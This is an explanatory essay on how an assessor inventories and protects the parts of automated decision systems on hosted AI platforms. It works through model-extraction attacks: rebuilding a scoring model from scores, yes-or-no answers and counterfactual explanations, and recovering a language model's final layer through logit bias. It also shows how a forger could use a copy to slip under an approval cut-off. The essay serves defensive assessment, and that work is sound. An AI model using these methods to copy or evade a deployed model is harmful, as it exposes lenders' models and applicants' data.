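# Attacks on hosted AI platforms and the data behind automated decisions

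## What an automated decision on a hosted platform is made of

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision about a person, or to make most of it and have a member of staff confirm the result. Banks use it to decide on loans, employers to sift job applications, and public bodies to check benefit claims. The software usually contains at least one model, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers learned from past examples. Many organisations use a hosted AI platform, a service that runs models on its own or rented machines and lets customers use them over the internet.

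This raises the security question of whether an unauthorized person could reach the material that produces the decisions. That material includes the model weights (the numbers learned in training; anyone who has them and the model's design can run the model) and the training data (the records or texts behind those numbers), but also a good deal of ordinary text, settings and paperwork. An assessor has to list all of it, including copies, before testing any route an attacker could take, because a forgotten copy won't be tested.

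### One loan application, from form to decision

A lender that makes small personal loans might use two models, both running on hosted platforms. A small scoring model estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay. A language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, reads the payslips and bank statements that applicants upload. This lender and its figures are invented, but the parts of its system are ordinary.

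An applicant for an €8,000 loan fills in a form with her income, rent, employer and other debts, and uploads three payslips. The lender's software sends the text of the payslips to the language model with a prompt, which instructs the model to find her net monthly pay and check it against the form. Her pay includes overtime, so a search step fetches the page on overtime from the lender's policy manual and adds it to the prompt. Pages fetched this way are called retrieved documents. The language model returns a net monthly pay of €2,400.

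Next the software turns the data into features, the values that the scoring model takes as input. One feature might be monthly debt payments divided by income, and another the number of months in the current job. The scoring model combines them and returns 0.11, an estimated 11 percent chance of default. A rule then compares that score with two cut-offs. The lender approves applications that score below 0.08, declines those above 0.20 and sends the rest to a loan officer, so this one goes to the officer. Finally, the software logs the form, the payslip text, the features, the score and the outcome, because the lender may have to explain the decision later.

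The decision pipeline is everything between the applicant's data and the decision, including the logs. The models in it were built from training data. The scoring model was trained on the lender's records of past loans, each marked as repaid or not, and the language model on a very large body of text that the lender has never seen. Each system that calls another uses a credential, which is a password, key or token that the other system accepts as proof of the right to enter. The lender's software holds one for the language model, one for the platform that runs the scoring model and one for its own database.

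Attackers would want these things for different reasons. A fraud ring with the scoring model's weights could privately test thousands of made-up applicants until one passed. The training records are worth money as personal financial histories, even to someone with no interest in the model. The prompt and the policy pages show what the lender checks and what it takes on trust. A forger could use the two cut-offs to work out how good a false application has to be. The log is probably the easiest part to underrate, but it holds copies of nearly everything else in one place. A credential is useful only for getting access to the other parts.

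### Where each part sits

Who has to guard these parts depends on how the lender buys its models. Four arrangements cover most cases. The lender can send requests to a laboratory's closed model over an interface and receive answers but never the weights. It can put its own model on a shared platform as a tenant, one of several customers whose data and models share the machines. It can run a model server itself, on machines it owns or rents. Or it can buy a vendor's finished decision product, which takes an application and returns a score or a verdict. The table shows who is usually responsible for each part, though a particular contract may change any cell.

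| Part | Closed model over an interface | Own model on a shared platform | Self-run model server | Vendor's decision product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Laboratory's machines | Platform's storage, under the lender's account | Machines the lender controls | Vendor, or a platform the vendor rents |
| Training data | Laboratory | Lender, plus any copy it uploaded for training | Lender; for a downloaded model, the original maker | Vendor, possibly pooled from several customers |
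| Features, prompts, retrieved documents | Lender, with a copy to the laboratory in each request | Lender, with a copy to the platform in each request | Lender | Mostly vendor |
| Rules and cut-offs | Lender | Lender | Lender | Vendor, with some settings open to the lender |
| Logs | Lender and laboratory | Lender and platform | Lender | Vendor, with an extract for the lender |
| Credentials | Lender's key to the interface | Lender's account keys; platform staff's own keys | Lender's administrator accounts | Lender's login; vendor's keys to its suppliers |

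The example lender falls into two columns. Its language model is a laboratory's closed model, and its scoring model is its own, hosted on a shared platform. The lender never had the language model's weights, so it cannot lose them, but its applicants' payslips leave its systems with every request. It can lose the scoring model's weights, which it owns but stores on another company's disks.

If the lender ran the server itself, it would keep everything in-house. That would be safer only if the lender guarded its machines better than a platform does, which is not obvious for a small firm.

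A finished product is the hardest case to list, because the customer may not be able to fill in its own column. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American non-profit, asked public agencies about Fraudcaster, a benefits-fraud product they buy from Pondera Solutions. Some agencies released contracts that promised validation tests. When the centre asked for the test results, agencies stonewalled or called them proprietary or confidential, and after years of requests the centre still did not have a full list of the input variables. The agencies may well have known more than they released. Still, a lender should check that its own contract entitles it to at least a list of the inputs and where the vendor keeps them.

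### Reading, altering, and where the attacker stands

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, which fails when an unauthorized person reads something, from integrity, which fails when an unauthorized person alters it. They also consider availability, whether the system stays up, but this has less to do with who controls a decision. Confidentiality and integrity can fail independently. A thief who copies the scoring model's weights does not change any decisions, and the lender may never notice the theft. An attacker may also be able to alter a decision without stealing anything.

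An attacker who wants the applicant with the score of 0.11 approved without an officer's review could raise the approval cut-off from 0.08 to 0.12. He could also change her income from €2,400 to €4,200 before the features are computed, so that the scoring model returns a lower score, or he could replace the model's weights. Raising the cut-off is the crudest method, since it also approves everybody else who scores between 0.08 and 0.12, and a sudden rise in approvals might reveal the change. The false income affects only her application, and the lender would find nothing odd in the log without comparing the logged figure with the original payslips.

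Reading can also make altering easier. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), public authorities have typically refused to disclose their fraud models on the grounds that disclosure would increase fraud or that the technology was proprietary. The fraud argument has some force for models that use exact thresholds. If the estimated risk falls once an applicant has spent a certain number of days at one address, a person who has seen the threshold knows what to claim. The argument has much less force for features that applicants cannot change, such as their age, or that the lender verifies. The damage from reading therefore depends on how many features rely on what applicants report about themselves.

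What an attacker can read or alter depends on where he starts. There are four positions to keep apart:

- **Query access** is the ability to send inputs to a model and see its outputs, and nothing more. Every loan applicant has a thin version of it, one form and one answer. A paying customer of the laboratory has a much fuller one.
- **Another tenant** has a legitimate account on the same platform as the lender and tries to get across the separation between customers.
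- **An intruder in the platform** has broken into the operator's own systems, perhaps with a stolen credential, and may be able to reach many tenants' files at once.
- **An insider** already has access through a job at the lender, the platform or a vendor. Insiders include careless people as well as disloyal ones.

One person can hold different positions towards different parts. The lender's engineer is an insider for the cut-offs but has only query access to the language model. An outsider who steals that engineer's credential gets the same mix of access. An assessor should therefore ask what position an attacker holds towards each part, rather than give the attacker a single label.

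An attacker's position is also different from their capability. The research organisation RAND grades attackers in five classes by resources and skill, but a weak attacker in a good position can do more harm than a strong one outside. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that drew on 20 specialists, participants rated human intelligence (gathering information through people) and weaknesses in the defender's staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for attackers of every class. These ratings are expert judgments, not measured rates, and they concern the trade secrets of the most advanced AI developers. Applying them to a lender is an extrapolation, but a fairly safe one, since lenders also have staff and procedures.

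### Why "the algorithm" is not one object

Tony Paris, a lawyer, represents people accused of fraud through MiDAS, the system Michigan uses to detect fraud in unemployment claims. Years into the litigation, he told Feathers, "I still don't know if we've actually seen the formal algorithm." This was partly because of secrecy, but he also spoke of the algorithm as one thing, and no single part of the lender's pipeline fits that description. Someone who asked to see the lender's algorithm could reasonably receive the weights, the training code, the list of features, the prompt or the two cut-offs, each of which would show something different about how the pipeline works.

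Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw a cleaner distinction, separating model weights and raw datasets from "algorithmic insights", the novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or similar qualities. Public knowledge counts only if a firm has packaged it into a proprietary implementation. The distinction matters for security because weights are files that an organisation can keep on a few guarded machines, while know-how is harder to confine. Their example is a training recipe that exists at once as code, as internal documentation and in its developers' heads. A thief could copy the code, take the document or get a developer to talk.

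How hard an insight is to protect depends on its size, the number of people who need it for their work, the medium that holds it, and its observability, which is how much an outsider can infer from the system's behaviour without getting in. An idea that fits in two sentences is harder to keep secret than a system of tens of thousands of lines. The report finds no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

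A thief can use stolen model weights immediately, while stolen know-how helps with building later models, provided the thief has the data, computing power and staff to apply it. In the lender's case, a rival lender has its own loan records and analysts, so it might gain more from a good method for deriving features from bank statements than from the model file. A fraud ring wants the file because it has no use for methods.

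The categories are not fully separate, however. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. Their division also leaves a gap when applied to lenders instead of AI developers. Much of a lender's method is public knowledge and falls outside the definition, though a clever prompt might fall inside it. The cut-offs and the approval rule determine who gets a loan, but they are neither weights nor data, and it would be a stretch to call 0.08 and 0.20 an insight. A lender's list therefore needs another heading for rules and settings, which may be the most important one for integrity.

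### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model in outsiders' hands

Outsiders rarely get enough of this material to show what each piece can be used for. An exception came in March 2023, when the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an analysis of Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model. The reporters got their material through freedom-of-information requests, not an attack, and one of the city's responses contained more than officials realised.

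Rotterdam's case is close to the lender's. Its model was a risk score of the kind that banks use to judge whether a customer will repay, as *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) points out. The consultancy Accenture helped to build it, and the city used it from 2017 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how it worked. The model passed 315 variables about a person through 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number, and each tree had up to nine questions. The software added up the 500 numbers and scaled the total to a score between 0 and 1. By that description, the whole model had at most 4,500 questions, which is tiny compared with a language model. Each year, on average, the 1,000 or so people with the highest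 scores faced an investigation.

The training data held records of roughly 12,700 people whom the city had already investigated. That total is calculated from the method note, where Braun and colleagues say a representative sample would have contained about 880 people under 27, or 6.93 percent of the sample.

The city released the parts of the system separately. In reply to the first request, it released the source code used to train the model, the list of variables with their relative importance, evaluations of the model's performance and a handbook for its data scientists. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), an independent Dutch advisory report on the model, confirms that technical documentation and performance figures became public in this way. The city released the model file about a year later. According to Lighthouse Reports,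 it did so when it faced the prospect of court action. Dozens of other cities had received similar requests, but none released as much.

Rotterdam refused to release the training data, on privacy grounds. Instead, it sent a web page of histograms showing how each variable was distributed. The reporters opened the page's source code and found the real rows of data behind the charts. The rows had no names, phone numbers or postcodes, and no labels showing who had committed fraud. The city confirmed that "this should not have happened" and reported the matter to its privacy officer. The reporters moved the data to a secure location, restricted access and decided to delete it after publication.

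Confidentiality failed here even without an attacker, because a chart gave people personal records that the city had decided to keep from them. Dashboards, evaluation reports and files sent to auditors therefore belong on the lender's list of what it holds, since any of them may contain the records they summarise.

The reporters' findings depended on which piece they had. The city's own evaluations were enough to show that the model was only 50 percent better at finding fraud than random selection. The list of variables was enough to critique what the city had chosen to measure, as van Schie and colleagues did using a list from a city alderman's public letter in 2021. To find out what the model did with those variables, the reporters needed the model file and realistic profiles of people to run through it.

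Using the model and its training data, Braun and colleagues made two copies of the data, changed everybody to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and scored every row in each. The same people were 1.25 times as likely to score in the top tenth when listed as women as when listed as men. By the same method, speaking poor Dutch made people about 2.2 times as likely to reach the top tenth as speaking good Dutch. A combined profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to reach it as a single Dutch man. The data also revealed a weakness that no description of the model would have shown. Age was by far the most important variable, but only 52 people in the training data were under 27.

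The reporters' results show how the model treated different people, but not how accurate it was for each group. Because the labels were missing, they could not test whether the model was wrong more often about women than about men, or whether higher scores tracked higher rates of recorded fraud. They also had only the training data, in which around half the people had some irregularity on record, compared with about 21 percent in a random sample of recipients.

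A single handover of the model file let anyone with a browser query the model. *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, the designer's account of a public website, describes how the site runs the actual model on any 315 values a visitor enters, then prints the path through all 500 trees, including the thresholds. One tree splits on whether a person has lived at the same address for less than 4,550 days. The reporters also worked out more than 130 dependencies between variables from the source code and the data, and used them to build an artificial dataset that resembles the real one but contains no real people. Two years later, Versluis (2025) reused the published scripts and synthetic data generator to train similar models for *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft. These uses served public scrutiny, but a thief who took such a file from a lender could have done the same things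 with it, and the lender could not have recovered the copies.

The affair also shows how an organisation's own list can go wrong. In 2021 *gekleurde technologie*, a report by Rotterdam's audit office (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), had warned that the city had too little overview of the algorithms it used. El Aazani and colleagues worry about systems that run for years as "pilots" while staff come to depend on them; a lender with a trial model in live use should list it like any other. In *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the city states that the algorithm did not process information such as nationality, age or health status. The English text is a machine translation, so some nuance may be missing. But the trees printed in *Rotterdam Risk Scores* contain thresholds for age and for days with physical problems, so an assessor who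 had copied the register entry into the inventory would have left out the model's most important input.

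## Testing whether a scoring model can be copied through its answers

Rotterdam handed its model file to reporters. A lender that never releases its file still gives out the model's answers, and an attacker may be able to use those to rebuild the file if the scoring model is small. Researchers call this model extraction. It needs only query access, the least an attacker can have, so it makes sense to test it before any attack that requires breaking in. Most of the test is finding out what each answer contains and what the attacker has to pay for it.

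### Recovering a model from four scores

Logistic regression is one of the most popular methods for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome such as default. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the intercept, and converts the total into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here x stands for the features, w for the weights and b for the intercept, and w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight. Anyone who sees p can reverse the conversion:

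ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The left side is called the log-odds. An attacker who made up the applicant knows x, so each answer gives him a linear equation in which only the weights and the intercept are unknown. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them if the equations are independent, meaning that none follows from the others.

Suppose the lender's scoring model uses only three features: the share of income spent on debt payments, the years in the current job divided by five, and the number of payments missed in the past year. The weights are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The attacker submits one application with every feature set to 0, and three more that each set a different feature to 1 and the others to 0.

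| Debt share, job, missed payments | Score | Log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.2689 | −1.00 | b = −1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.6225 | 0.50 | first weight = 0.50 + 1 = 1.5 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.1192 | −2.00 | second weight = −2.00 + 1 = −1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.4378 | −0.25 | third weight = −0.25 + 1 = 0.75 |

The attacker now has the whole model and can run it on his own computer. If the loan applicant from the opening example spends a fifth of her income on debts, has had her job for seven years and has missed no payments, her log-odds are −1 + 0.3 − 1.4 = −2.1. This gives a score of 0.11, so a loan officer reviews her application. If the attacker also knows that the approval cut-off is 0.08, he can look for the smallest lie that avoids the review. Hiding all her debts would lower the score only to 0.083, but claiming eight years and nine months in the job would lower it to 0.079 and avoid the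 review.

If the platform rounds its scores to one decimal, the attacker sees 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4. The same arithmetic then gives an intercept of about −0.85 and weights of about (1.25, −1.35, 0.44). The signs are right but the sizes are wrong, and time in the job now appears to matter more than debt. This copy gives the applicant a score of 0.077 and wrongly predicts that she will be approved without review.

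Rounding protects the model less than this suggests, because the attacker can send more than four queries. A score rounded to one decimal switches from 0.1 to 0.2 when the true score passes 0.15. By changing one feature in small steps until the switch happens, the attacker learns that the true score at that point is about 0.15. With rounding, each equation therefore takes several queries instead of one.

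### What yes and no still reveal

The same attack works when the lender gives out only decisions, not scores. The lender declines applicants who score above 0.20, which corresponds to log-odds of −1.39, so its decisions divide all possible applicants along a flat boundary. An attacker can take an applicant who passes and one who fails, differing in one feature, and repeatedly halve the gap between them by testing its midpoint. Ten answers locate the boundary to about a thousandth of the original gap. With three features, three well-chosen points determine the boundary, so the attacker needs about thirty decisions, compared with four scores.

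The attacker learns slightly less from decisions alone, because they reveal the weights only relative to one another. Doubling every weight along with the distance to the cut-off would leave every decision the same. He cannot work out that the applicant's score is 0.11, but he can find out that one missed payment counts as much as three and three-quarter years in the job, which is probably enough for a forger.

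### The attacks on Amazon and BigML

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gave the first well-known demonstration that models on commercial services could be copied through their answers. Amazon and BigML let customers upload data, train a model on it and send it queries. The researchers attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts, and they told the companies about the results in February 2016. The table combines these attacks with tests the researchers ran on their own computers.

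| Model | What the attacker saw | Queries | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regressions, about 40 features on average | Exact scores | 41 on average | 100% |
| The same models | Yes or no only | 827 on average | Over 99% |
| Amazon, logistic regression on income data | Exact scores | 1,485 | 100% |
| BigML, decision tree for credit risk | Decision and confidence value | 1,150 | 100% |
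| Small neural network with 2,225 weights | Exact scores | 11,125 | 99.96% |

Copying Amazon's model took far more than d + 1 queries because the service sorted each numeric feature into bins that held equal shares of the training records, a step that Amazon only partly documented. The researchers first had to find the bin edges, which also reveal how the training data were spread. The attack still took only two and a half minutes and cost 15 cents.

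The credit-risk tree needed a different method because a decision tree has no weights to solve for. Everyone who reaches the same end point of the tree, called a leaf, gets the same answer. BigML returned a confidence value with five decimals, which the researchers used to identify the leaf. They changed one feature at a time and found the tree's thresholds by seeing where the confidence value changed. The tree had 26 leaves, and they recovered every path in under eleven minutes. They already had the list of features, with their types and ranges, from BigML's public gallery.

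Larger trees took more queries to copy. A tree for tax data with 318 leaves took 29,609 queries, or 101,057 when the attacker could not leave features blank. Tramèr and colleagues did not try ensembles, which combine the outputs of many models, but they suspected these would be harder to copy. Rotterdam's model was an ensemble of 500 trees, so a single score would not have identified a path through any one of them.

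### A copy that is right and a copy that agrees

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish a copy's accuracy from its fidelity. Accuracy is how often the copy correctly predicts the real outcome, such as whether an applicant will repay. Fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, errors included. If the lender's model and a copy each misjudge 10 percent of applicants, with no overlap, both are 90 percent accurate but they disagree about a fifth of all applicants. The four-query copy meets the strictest standard of fidelity, functional equivalence, which means that it agrees with the original on every possible input.

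A fraud ring wants fidelity, meaning a copy that matches the original even where it is wrong, because it is looking for people who will never repay but score below 0.08. A rival lender wants accuracy and would welcome a copy that corrected some of the original's mistakes.

Neural networks are hard to copy with high fidelity. The usual attack collects the original's answers and trains a new network on them. Jagielski and colleagues tested this attack under ideal conditions, giving the attacker the original's own training images, which were small pictures of clothing. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4 percent of test images. Starting from the same random values and using the training data in the same order raised agreement only to 93.7 percent, because small variations in the graphics hardware made the training runs diverge. On random inputs, agreement fell to about 60 percent.

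The researchers could avoid this ceiling by solving for the weights directly, but only when the network had a single hidden layer and returned scores at full 64-bit precision. A two-outcome credit model may well behave differently from a ten-way clothing classifier, so the 93 percent figure does not carry over. I expect the general order to hold, so the simple models that lenders can explain most easily would also be the easiest to copy exactly.

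An assessor who builds a test copy of the lender's model should compare its outputs with the original's on both past applications and random inputs. The past applications show how useful the copy would be on ordinary cases. The random inputs show whether it also matches the original on inputs that ordinary applicants never submit but a forger could.

### From an open interface to a loan form

The 2016 attacks depended on favourable conditions. The attackers knew or could find out which features the model used, and they could submit any combination of values. Queries also cost almost nothing, with Amazon charging a hundredth of a cent each.

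All of this may hold if the lender sells its score to partners through an open interface. A loan form is much less convenient for an attacker because it asks for income and debts, not the ratio that the lender computes from them, and some features may come from credit bureau records that the applicant cannot edit. The four test applicants above would also look absurd. For example, one spends her entire income on debts and started her job today. Jagielski and colleagues agree that attackers find it harder to infer the features than the possible outcomes, though their preliminary work suggested that this would not stop an attack.

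The biggest change is the price. At Amazon's rate, the 827 yes-or-no answers in the table would have cost about 8 cents. Getting them through the loan form would take 827 applications, each with its own identity and payslips. If a usable false identity cost €50 (an invented figure), the ring would spend about €41,000, slightly more than the value of five €8,000 loans. A large ring could still earn that back.

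A fraud ring probably wouldn't need to copy the whole model. Tramèr and colleagues note that evading a model is generally easier than extracting it, in theory and in practice. A ring that plans to submit forty similar false applications only needs to know where the model's decision boundary lies near that one profile, and it could learn this from a couple of dozen trial applications.

An attacker may also be able to bypass the form. An online eligibility checker that takes a few numbers and needs no proof of identity is close to an open interface. If the lender sets its interest rate by risk, the quoted rate reveals a rounded score, and a broker's login may return the exact score. Anyone who holds the lender's credential for the platform can query the scoring model directly, where the four-query arithmetic applies in full. The assessor should list every place where the system returns an answer,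 and record how detailed each answer is, who can ask, and how much money or effort another query takes.

It is unclear how often criminals copy lenders' scoring models this way. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) singles out finance as particularly vulnerable and calls extraction a systemic threat to hosted services. But its "striking real-world example" is a $35 million voice fraud in the United Arab Emirates, which has little bearing on credit scores. Most measured results come from researchers attacking public data sets or their own models. The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that they are rare, because a patient thief's queries would look ordinary.

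### Explanations as a further output

Lenders often have to tell people why they were refused, and researchers increasingly study what an attacker can do with such explanations. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of which aim at extraction, or copying the model.

The most revealing kind is the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each feature changed slightly. For a logistic regression, the gradient equals the weights multiplied by p(1 − p). At the all-zero input, the lender's model has p = 0.2689, so p(1 − p) is 0.1966 and the gradient is (0.295, −0.197, 0.147). Dividing by 0.1966 recovers the weights, (1.5, −1, 0.75). The score supplies the intercept, so one query now reveals all four parameters, which would take four queries using scores alone.

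In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) measured how much gradients reduce the number of queries needed to copy an image classifier. Copying a one-layer model with 784 inputs took one gradient query, compared with 784 ordinary ones. For a small convolutional network, a common design for images, ten gradient queries produced a copy with 95 percent accuracy, which took about 1,000 ordinary queries. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do, made practically no difference. For larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries by a factor of about ten. These experiments assumed a service that returns gradients on request, but a letter to a refused applicant is unlikely to include them.

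A letter is more likely to contain a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar applicant who would have got a different result, such as "With eight years and nine months in your job, we would have approved you without review." This gives the attacker a point on the decision boundary that they would otherwise have had to find by repeated testing. A dishonest applicant can also learn from it what to claim, without copying the model.

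In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020), Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs used such explanations to build faithful copies of models from few queries. Oksuz and colleagues report that the copy reached about 93 percent fidelity on a public income data set after 1,000 queries, although the attacker knew only how each feature was distributed on its own. *DualCF* (2022) reduced the number of queries further by also requesting the counterfactual of each counterfactual, which gives a point on each side of the model's decision boundary.

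Later attacks recover some models exactly. Oksuz and colleagues describe work by Khouna and colleagues that rebuilt decision trees and random forests from counterfactuals, often with far fewer queries than the 2016 method for trees. This weakens the earlier hope that ensembles would resist copying, at least where the lender supplies explanations. Otto and colleagues did the same for linear models with a few targeted queries. Both attacks need counterfactuals that are the nearest possible or close to it, so a letter that rounds to whole years and mentions one feature reveals less.

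The letter can also expose private information about the applicant. Some tools explain a score by listing how much each feature contributed. In a linear model, a feature's contribution to the log-odds is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the average applicant has been in the job for five years, the example applicant's time in the job contributes −1 × (1.4 − 1) = −0.4, and anyone who has the weights and the averages can work back from −0.4 to seven years. Oksuz and colleagues report that researchers have reconstructed private inputs from such reports on services run by Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker in that work had obtained another customer's report, so explanation letters need the same protection as the application.

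### The right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

In the European Union, a lender can't deal with all this by refusing to explain its decisions. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her as a bad credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more. The Austrian court noted that the information the company had already given her suggested her credit standing was very good.

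An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to tell the woman it had scored what formula it used, what value it had assigned to her for each factor, and within which intervals different data received the same value. For a simple score, that would nearly reveal the model. The Court of Justice instead held that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court also cited official guidelines under which a company need not disclose the full algorithm.

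So the lender doesn't have to publish its weights. But the Court said that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is very close to a counterfactual explanation, which is one of the more useful kinds for copying a model. The conflict between explaining decisions and protecting the model is limited, because the right entitles each person to an explanation of her own case and doesn't oblige the lender to explain thousands of invented ones.

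The Court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in that particular case. National law may not exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. The risk that an attacker could use a specific detail may therefore justify the lender in withholding that detail, but not in sending a letter that explains nothing. The lender should also expect to show the authority what it withheld, which creates another copy to record in the inventory.

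### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to give out less detail where nobody needs it. An applicant needs the decision and the reasons, and a broker may need a risk band, but neither needs a score to four decimals. The loan officer can still see the full score inside the lender's own system. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimals did nothing to protect their multi-class regression models. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one based on decisions alone. Rounding protected most of their decision trees better, and the attack became much less effective at three or four decimals. Removing scores altogether raised the average number of queries needed to copy a logistic regression from 41 to 827. The extra queries would greatly hinder an attacker who had to submit each one through a loan form, but would hardly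 slow one using an open interface.

The lender should also refuse queries with blank features, unless honest users depend on them. Without blanks, the attack on the credit-risk tree needed 1,722 queries instead of 1,150. This gain in protection was modest, but it was greater for larger trees.

A query limit helps only if it is lower than the number of queries an attacker needs. For a model that returns exact scores, that number could be 41. A busy broker might send more applications than that in a morning, so a limit low enough to stop the attacker would also stop the broker. Limits work better where outsiders see only decisions, but a ring can spread its queries over many accounts. Oksuz and colleagues argue that watching for high query volumes becomes a less convincing defence as attacks need fewer queries.

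Identity checks add effort to each query and make it harder to open many accounts. They also deter some honest applicants and leave the lender with more identity documents to protect. They don't stop a partner or an insider who already has legitimate access. I would add them to the eligibility checker first if it returns anything more detailed than "likely" or "unlikely". Otherwise, I would leave the checker open.

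Explanations need more care, so the lender can give only one per real application, use round figures, and refuse to explain hypothetical cases. *DualCF* suggests monitoring for malicious queries and restricting counterfactuals to one direction, so that an attacker can't request one that crosses back over the decision boundary. It also suggests adding superfluous features to mislead attackers, but this looks unwise for a European lender that must explain the principles it actually applied. Adding random noise to counterfactuals may similarly mislead an honest applicant about what to change, although Oksuz and colleagues cite a study in which explanations generated with formal privacy protection lost most of their usefulness for extraction.

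None of these measures helps once a copy exists, but checking the facts that a copy would lead someone to falsify still does. In the example, the forger's best move was to claim another year and nine months in the job, which an employment contract with a start date would expose. Checking contracts takes staff time, so the lender could begin with applicants who end up just below a cut-off.

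## Judging what a language model's interface reveals about its weights

The lender's scoring model was easy to copy because each answer gave the attacker one equation in a few unknowns. The language model that reads the payslips probably has billions of weights in dozens of layers, and nobody has published a way to solve for all of them from its answers. In 2024, however, researchers with only query access recovered the final layer of two language models that OpenAI was selling. The weights they recovered differ from the real ones by an unknown change of coordinates. An assessor needs to know how much this attack reveals and which interfaces still allow it. Rivals can also use a model's answers to train an imitation that behaves like the original but contains none of its weights, a practice called distillation.

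### Counting the columns of a hidden matrix

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits into probabilities and picks the next token. The final layer calculates the logits in a single multiplication:

z = Wh

Here h is the hidden state, a list of d numbers that the earlier layers compute from the prompt. W is a matrix of weights with one row per token and d columns, and z holds the logits. Vocabularies are much larger than d. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and a d between 4,096 and 8,192.

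Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) exploited this mismatch in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Every z is a weighted sum of the same d columns of W, so the outputs can vary in only d independent ways, however many tokens there are. An invented model with five tokens and d = 2 shows how an attacker can detect this limit without access to the weights.

| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
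|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| net | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| gross | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| month | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| year | 1, −2 | −3 | 1 | 5 |

The hidden states behind the three prompts are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0), but the attacker sees only the logits. The first two columns of logits are not multiples of each other, so d must be at least 2. In every row, the third column equals twice the second minus the first. For "month", that is 2 × 5 − 0 = 10. A fourth prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns. As the attacker collects answers to varied prompts, the number of independent columns, called the rank, grows until it reaches d and then stops.

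Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. The researchers therefore computed singular values, which measure how strongly the outputs vary in each independent direction, and looked for the point where these drop to nearly zero. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a known d of 2,048, their estimate was within one of the correct value. For GPT-2 Small, which officially has a d of 768, they got 757 because the model uses only 757 dimensions.

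The same answers also give the attacker W, with one uncertainty. He can treat the first two columns of logits as his own version of the matrix, in which the row for "gross" is (3, 4) instead of (1, 1). Combined with a hidden state of (−1, 2), his version produces exactly the logits for prompt 3, just as the true W does with (5, 0). The two versions differ by an invertible 2-by-2 matrix G:

his W = true W × G, where G has the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1)

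The logits fit both versions equally well, so an attacker cannot determine G from them. For a model with d dimensions, G has d × d unknown entries. Carlini and colleagues show that he could in principle remove about half of this uncertainty but can never recover W exactly from a transformer, the design behind today's language models.

### The two settings that exposed the logits

OpenAI's interface had two settings that look harmless separately. It returned log-probabilities, rather than logits, for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the logits of up to 300 tokens, which they used to steer the output or rule out certain words.

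Suppose the toy model's interface shows only the top two tokens. For prompt 1, "year" has the lowest logit, −3, so the attacker doesn't see it. If he adds a bias of 8, its logit rises to 5 and "year" appears alongside "gross", which has 3. The conversion to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from both, so they still differ by 2. The attacker then subtracts the bias and learns that the original logit for "year" is 6 below that for "gross". By doing this for each token, he gets all the logits relative to "gross", which is enough for the rank argument.

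Carlini and colleagues attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension d | Cost of finding d | Cost of finding W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
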